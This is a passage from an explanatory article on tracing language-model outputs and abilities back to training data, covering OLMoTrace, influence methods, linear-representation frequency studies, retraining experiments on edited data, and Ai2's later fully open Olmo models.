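Shaib and colleagues also looked for loose copies by comparing parts of speech. They gave OLMo the first 50 tokens of passages that were very common in the Dolma sample. It continued 5.3% of them word for word and 6.4%, including those, with the same sequence of parts of speech. One continuation matched the original sentence except that a rent of $5.94 per square foot became $13.92. Because the passages were chosen for being common, these rates are a poor guide to how often OLMo copies in ordinary use.

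### From a match to a cause

Liu and colleagues warn that the documents OLMoTrace finds "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the output, or as evidence for what it says. In one of their examples, OLMo solved a problem from the AIME 2024 math competition, and OLMoTrace found one step, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 items from 10, word for word in the post-training data. The step uses a textbook formula in standard notation, so OLMoTrace would highlight the same text whether the model copied the line or learned the formula from many other examples and applied it.

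Boilerplate such as the Apache license raises a different problem. The license is long and contains unusual words, so it should easily pass OLMoTrace's filter against common phrases. If a corpus has 45,000 copies, the tool shows ten at random, and a model trained without those ten would almost certainly reproduce the license just as well.

The most important part of a response may be too short to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by OLMo 2. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. A decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning and contains little text to match, so this difference does not show that the decisions depended less on the training data.

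As with benchmark questions, exact matching misses near-copies. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), a different Liu, with Choquette-Choo and colleagues, collected 50-token passages that a model could complete from memory. They deleted every exact copy from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete up to 40% of the passages. They checked a few of these at random and found near-duplicates of each one still in the corpus. When they instead deleted any text that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share fell to about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

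Code is easy to disguise in this way because a programmer can rename the variables without changing what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on renamed code. OLMoTrace did better than another method on 7-token snippets but much worse on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Each new name breaks the match, so only short fragments still match, and many files share those fragments.

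### Estimating influence

Influence methods try to measure cause more directly, by estimating how much a training document changed the probability of an output. They compare two gradients: the adjustment to the parameters that would make the output more probable, and the one that training on the document would produce. If the two point the same way, the document gets a high score. In symbols, the score is

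*g*(output)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(document)

where *g* is the gradient of the loss and *H*, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves around the current parameters. *H* is far too large to compute for a language model, so practical methods approximate it.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared their influence method, TrackStar, with plain BM25 word matching. They used an 8-billion-parameter model, its entire training corpus (C4), and about 5,400 facts. BM25 was better at finding documents that state the fact, with at least one in its top ten results for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But when they trained the model for one more step on each retrieved document, TrackStar's documents raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for BM25's.

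For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top-ranked document was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name, in which case its answer didn't come from a document stating the fact.

However, testing with an extra training step favors TrackStar, because that step is a gradient update, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. The test also measures what would change the finished model, not what shaped it during pretraining.

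Influence methods have done worse in later tests. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. The influence method TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact had 50 differently worded ones. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts. Changing the loss function and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens improved the influence methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. Much of their weakness therefore came from how they computed their scores.

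*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models, two of them from the OLMo family. Methods based on word overlap, similar meaning and gradients generally ranked the training documents quite differently, so researchers can't assume that one kind of method can replace another.

Compute and storage requirements still limit the use of influence methods on full pretraining corpora. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) traces OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, but only to their fine-tuning data. TrackStar's index of C4 uses 87 terabytes for 160 billion tokens. OLMoTrace fits 4.6 trillion tokens on 40 terabytes of disk, about one-sixtieth as much storage per token.

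## Linking a model's abilities to its training data

Tracing tools work on one output at a time, but researchers also want to know why a model has an ability, such as naming the capital of almost any country. In 2025 Elazar co-authored two studies of this question that rely on OLMo's published data. The first compares how a model represents facts with how often those facts appear in its training text. In the second, the researchers edited the text and repeated part of the training.

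### Linear representations and word counts

As a model processes text, each layer updates a hidden state for every token, a long list of numbers holding what the model has computed so far. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", many layers of complicated arithmetic separate the hidden state for "Miles Davis" from the one that yields "trumpet". For some relations, though, one simple formula gives nearly the same result for every musician and instrument:

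*o* ≈ *W* *s* + *b*

Here *s* is the subject's hidden state at a middle layer, and *o* is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the object. The matrix *W* and the vector *b* are the same for every subject in the relation. If the formula works, the model has a linear representation of the relation.

Earlier researchers had found such representations for some relations but not others. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether frequency in the training data accounts for the difference. Elazar and Sarah Wiegreffe were co-senior authors. The measurement has three steps:

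1. Take eight examples of the relation and record *s* and *o* for each.
2. For each example, calculate how much every number in *o* would change if each number in *s* changed slightly. The average of these rates, scaled up by a constant because it tends to be too small, is *W*. The average remainder is *b*.
3. Use the formula to edit a subject's hidden state so that the model should give another answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The share of edits that work is the causality score. The researchers treated a score above 0.9 as almost perfectly linear.

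They then counted how often each subject and object appeared together in a training sequence, the fixed-length stretch of text a model processes at once. Searching two trillion tokens of Dolma for about 10,000 terms took roughly a day on 900 processors. Because OLMo's data order is public, they could work out how often each pair had appeared in training by each of eight checkpoints. They also tested GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. They had no record of its batches, so they used WIMBD to count pairs in the whole of The Pile.

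Across 24 relations, the average co-occurrence count correlated strongly with the causality score (r = 0.82). Counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59) correlated less strongly. Average causality passed 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. These thresholds held at every stage of training. Relations that had already passed them at the first checkpoint tested, after 41 billion tokens, were very likely to be linear by then. This helps to rule out the explanation that counts and skills both just grow as training goes on.

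A model can recall a fact without a linear representation of it. OLMo 7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples, but the causality score for this relation was only 44%. On average, a star and its constellation co-occurred about 21 times in the whole corpus.

Frequency may still be a proxy for other properties of the text. Facts about countries are more common than facts about stars, but they also tend to appear in plainer and more varied sentences, and any of these differences might make a relation easier to represent linearly. Merullo and colleagues did not alter the training data, so they could not separate these causes. They also studied only 24 relations, and measurements of the same relation at eight checkpoints are not independent.

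### Predicting counts in data nobody can see

Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression model to estimate how often a term occurs in the corpus from how well the linear formula works for it and how confident the language model is in the right answer. For relations not used to fit the regression, the estimate for an object such as "The Beatles" was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. A regression that used only the language model's confidence and accuracy did about 30 percentage points worse.

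A regression fitted on OLMo worked nearly as well on GPT-J, with 65% of object estimates within a factor of ten, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. When the regression was fitted on GPT-J and applied to OLMo, the share was 49%, compared with 41% for the average. For subject-object pairs, the estimates were often little better than the average. Individual errors could be very large. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the regression's estimate was 5,826 when the researchers measured it through Prince William and 131 when they measured it through Prince Harry.

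If outsiders can estimate word counts from the weights, a developer has one less reason to publish the corpus. But the regression was fitted to known counts, and showing that it transferred required a second open corpus. To scale its estimates, it also needs the total number of training tokens, which a developer may not disclose. It needs hidden states too, which users of a commercial chatbot don't get. Rough counts, like a description of a corpus, also can't replace the text itself.

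### Editing the text and repeating the training

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out to test cause directly. Suppose a model first completes "The capital city of France is" correctly at a certain checkpoint. Their hypothesis was that documents mentioning both France and Paris, in the batches just before that checkpoint, had taught it the answer. They proceeded in three stages:

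1. Select facts that the model first got right at this checkpoint and kept getting right for some time afterwards.
2. Find the documents in the preceding batches that match those facts, for example by containing both names.
3. Replace those documents with unrelated ones of the same length, go back to the previous checkpoint and train again. Everything else stays the same, including the order of the remaining text.

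Nadkarni and colleagues then compared the new checkpoint with one they had retrained on the original text. They needed this control because even identical reruns gave different results, which they attribute to noise from spreading the computation over many GPUs. They repeated each run three to five times.

The experiments used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. For facts from ParaRel, a dataset that Elazar and others built in 2021, removing the documents with both names reduced accuracy but left it 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always guessing the most common answer. When every document with *either* name was removed, the models did not learn the facts at all. This change affected 17 to 44% of documents, but accuracy on all the other facts barely changed, which suggests that the removal had not simply damaged the training.

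In the opposite experiment, the researchers moved documents containing both names forward from the next batch, and the model learned more of the facts early, though never all of them.

Many exam questions have no pair of names to search for. For these, Nadkarni and colleagues searched for documents with BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace uses for ranking, and replaced the top 1,000 results for each question. The table shows accuracy before and after two changes: replacing these documents for questions the model had just learned, and adding relevant documents for questions it had not yet learned.

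| Questions | Model | Learned: original text (%) | Learned: documents removed (%) | Not yet learned: original text (%) | Not yet learned: documents added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | 89.8 | 76.0 | 21.3 | 29.1 |
| MMLU | 7B | 84.8 | 46.8 | 13.6 | 53.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 1B | 88.7 | 70.2 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | 78.0 | 65.3 | 14.9 | 34.5 |
| SciQ | 1B | 89.8 | 48.3 | 20.4 | 47.1 |
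| SciQ | 7B | 80.6 | 50.6 | 11.9 | 59.4 |

The third column shows how much the results vary between runs. The researchers chose these questions because the model had answered all of them correctly, but when they reran the same steps on the same text, the model missed 10 to 22% of them. Most effects in the table are far larger than this variation.

A smaller edit reduced gender bias. The models were better at working out whom a pronoun referred to when its gender matched the stereotype for a profession. Swapping the pronouns in documents that mention those professions narrowed the gap, although it changed less than 1% of the tokens. Each of these tests had only 18 to 91 sentence pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

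Removing the matching documents may have left so much knowledge intact because the model had learned part of a fact from earlier batches or pieced it together from several documents. The matching was also crude. GPT-5 judged that only 10 to 61% of the matched documents, depending on the dataset and method, contained enough information to answer the question. One document matched to "What do herpetologists study?" compared reptiles with amphibians at length but did not answer the question.

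Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that influence methods could choose the documents instead. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) tested a similar approach, rewriting the responses in training examples that an influence method had selected. This changed how the model handled questions with false premises much more than rewriting random examples did, but it had no consistent advantage on a scenario that had not been targeted.

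### What the reruns require

To reproduce training from an intermediate point, researchers need the checkpoint saved there, the exact batches that followed it, and the optimizer state, which is information from earlier steps used to decide how far to adjust each parameter. With only the final weights and a shuffled corpus, they could find every document about France and Paris, but they couldn't tell which ones the model had trained on by the time it first named Paris as France's capital. They could train the finished model further on edited text, but it would already give the right answer.

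A team with enough computing power could instead train its own model on any public corpus and save whatever checkpoints it needed. Nadkarni and colleagues partly did this, retraining the 1B model from scratch for 10,000 steps because they wanted a checkpoint every 500 steps. Researchers therefore can't do without the training text, while OLMo's published checkpoints mainly save them money and matter more as models get larger.

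Even so, the reruns were short (500 steps for the 1B model and 150 for the 7B), and all were near the start of pretraining. A fact that the model missed because of an edit would probably appear again in a later batch, so these experiments may show how to delay learning more than how to prevent it. Nadkarni and colleagues say they kept the experiments small because of computing costs, and they acknowledge that the small scale limits what they can conclude about finished models.

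### Changing the mix

In a coarser experiment led by people other than Elazar, the Dolma team trained small models on data with different shares of code. They tested the models on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, and on GSM8K's school math problems, which the models solved by writing programs.

| Code in the training data | bAbI score | GSM8K score, with programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | 11.8 |
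| 5% | 8.8 | 14.2 |
| 15% | 10.1 | 14.7 |

Because the team set the share of code, this is better evidence that code caused the gain than a correlation across existing models would be. Most of the gain came with the first 5% of code. It is less clear what the models gained. Training on code should help a model write programs whether or not it improves the model's reasoning, and a score of exactly zero on bAbI may mean that the model could not follow the answer format.

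*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026) examines training data at a level between single facts and whole categories. A Georgia Tech team that includes Mark Riedl used gradient-based influence scores to investigate which kinds of text support social reasoning in Olmo 3 7B. Scores for individual documents were too noisy, so the team combined them into 576 groups, one for each pairing of 24 topics with 24 formats. Social and scientific reasoning drew on clearly different groups. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* identifies dialogue-heavy interpersonal writing as a major source for social reasoning.

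The team then made the model "unlearn" documents from high-scoring topics. Unlearning influential literature hurt its social reasoning more than unlearning random documents on the same topic. They call this partial causal validation, which seems right, since making a finished model unlearn a document is not the same as never having trained on it.

### Whether small open models can stand in for larger ones

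All of these results come from models with at most 7 billion parameters, and size makes a difference even within that range. OLMo 1B needed about four times as many co-occurrences as OLMo 7B before its representations became linear. Merullo and colleagues decline to draw a trend from three models, and their thresholds are not a sound basis for predicting what a much larger model will do. In the exam-question experiments, adding documents helped the 7B model far more than the 1B model, but the two were at different points in training, so size may not be the reason.

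A small model is probably a fair guide to the direction of an effect, such as whether more mentions of a fact help a model learn it, but it is a poor guide to the effect's size. Researchers also can't use a small model to find the source of an ability it lacks.

Closed laboratories could run the same experiments on the models people actually use, since they have the data, the checkpoints and far more computing power. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how pretraining documents influenced the company's own models, and a laboratory could follow up such estimates by rerunning training. The results would benefit science even if the corpus stayed private, but outsiders could not check them or choose the questions. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI*, published in July 2026, argues that trust should come from independent examination of the evidence rather than a developer's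 assurances. Ai2 has an obvious interest in that view, but it can cite cases. In September it described how the interpretability company Goodfire had traced unwanted behavior in an Olmo model to individual examples in the later training data, and then tested targeted fixes.

Another objection is that open weights are enough for much of this research. Finding a linear representation, for instance, takes only the weights and some prompts. But researchers need the training data to explain why the representation is there, and sometimes just to interpret a result. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues give an example in *Olmo 3* (2025). Many studies of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers to problems, start from open-weight models with undisclosed training data. If that data is contaminated, a meaningless reward could raise scores as much as a real one, and researchers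 who can't search the data may credit their method with the gain.

### Later fully open models

Ai2 has responded to the problem of scale by building stronger open models. It released OLMo 2 with its data, code, training recipes and intermediate checkpoints. According to Ai2's *Language models*, the 32-billion-parameter version was the first fully open model to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic benchmarks. Those were older or cheaper OpenAI models, so this was progress, but OLMo 2 had not matched the most advanced models.

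Elazar is not an author of the OLMo 2 or Olmo 3 papers. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues published the checkpoints and data for every stage of training, including the pretraining mix of roughly 6 trillion tokens and the 9-trillion-token pool it came from. They also released a 150-billion-token sample for groups with less computing power, and models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so that others can study how pretraining data affects reinforcement learning.

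The largest reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, is close to Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size from Alibaba.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 67.3 |

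Olmo is better at math and much better at following instructions, but worse at programming and science. Ettinger and colleagues say it was trained on about one-sixth as many tokens. A fully open model can therefore be a reasonable substitute for open-weight models of its size, though the leading closed models are much stronger than either.

Training at this scale is expensive to repeat. The original 32B Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues at Google repeated a smaller run in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (2026). They trained the 7B model from scratch through its first two stages, using different software and Google's own chips. Their model matched the original on text held out from training, but few universities could do the same.

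The newest Olmo models, released on November 30, 2026, are small. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, all built by the same recipe and released with their data, code and 1,707 checkpoints. The smallest takes about a day to pretrain on a single machine with eight GPUs. A summary of the technical report on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Olmicro* (2026), lists optimizer states among the released files, so researchers have what they need for reruns like those in *Rewriting History*. The announcement is credited to Ai2 as a whole, so it doesn't show whether Elazar took part.

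Olmicro 2.7B averages 56.5 on Ai2's own set of benchmarks, about the same as SmolLM3 3B (56.7), which trained on more than twice as many tokens. It is weaker in math and code than the open-weight Qwen2.5 3B. Even the 275-million-parameter Olmicro answers multiple-choice questions well above chance, whereas the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the largest in its family, scores about at chance on MMLU. This lets researchers study abilities that small open models used to lack. Ai2 also fitted a trend line to the four smaller Olmicro models and predicted the largest model's average score to within 0.3 points. That is encouraging for work on small models, but it covers only average scores within one family, and the effect of editing a training document may not scale as smoothly. Results may also not apply to other models because most of Olmicro's layers use a recurrent design instead of standard attention.

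Ai2 is working on larger models too. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes training software designed to scale into the trillion-parameter range and calls it one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo. But many of the people who built the earlier models have left Ai2. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* reports that at least ten former Ai2 staff are at Microsoft, including Soldaini, Lo, Groeneveld and Walsh. Iz Beltagy, who worked on the first OLMo, has returned to Ai2 as a research lead on the Olmo team. Other groups, including Marin, Apertus and LLM360, also make fully open models, though Ettinger and colleagues found in late 2025 that these were weaker than Olmo 3.
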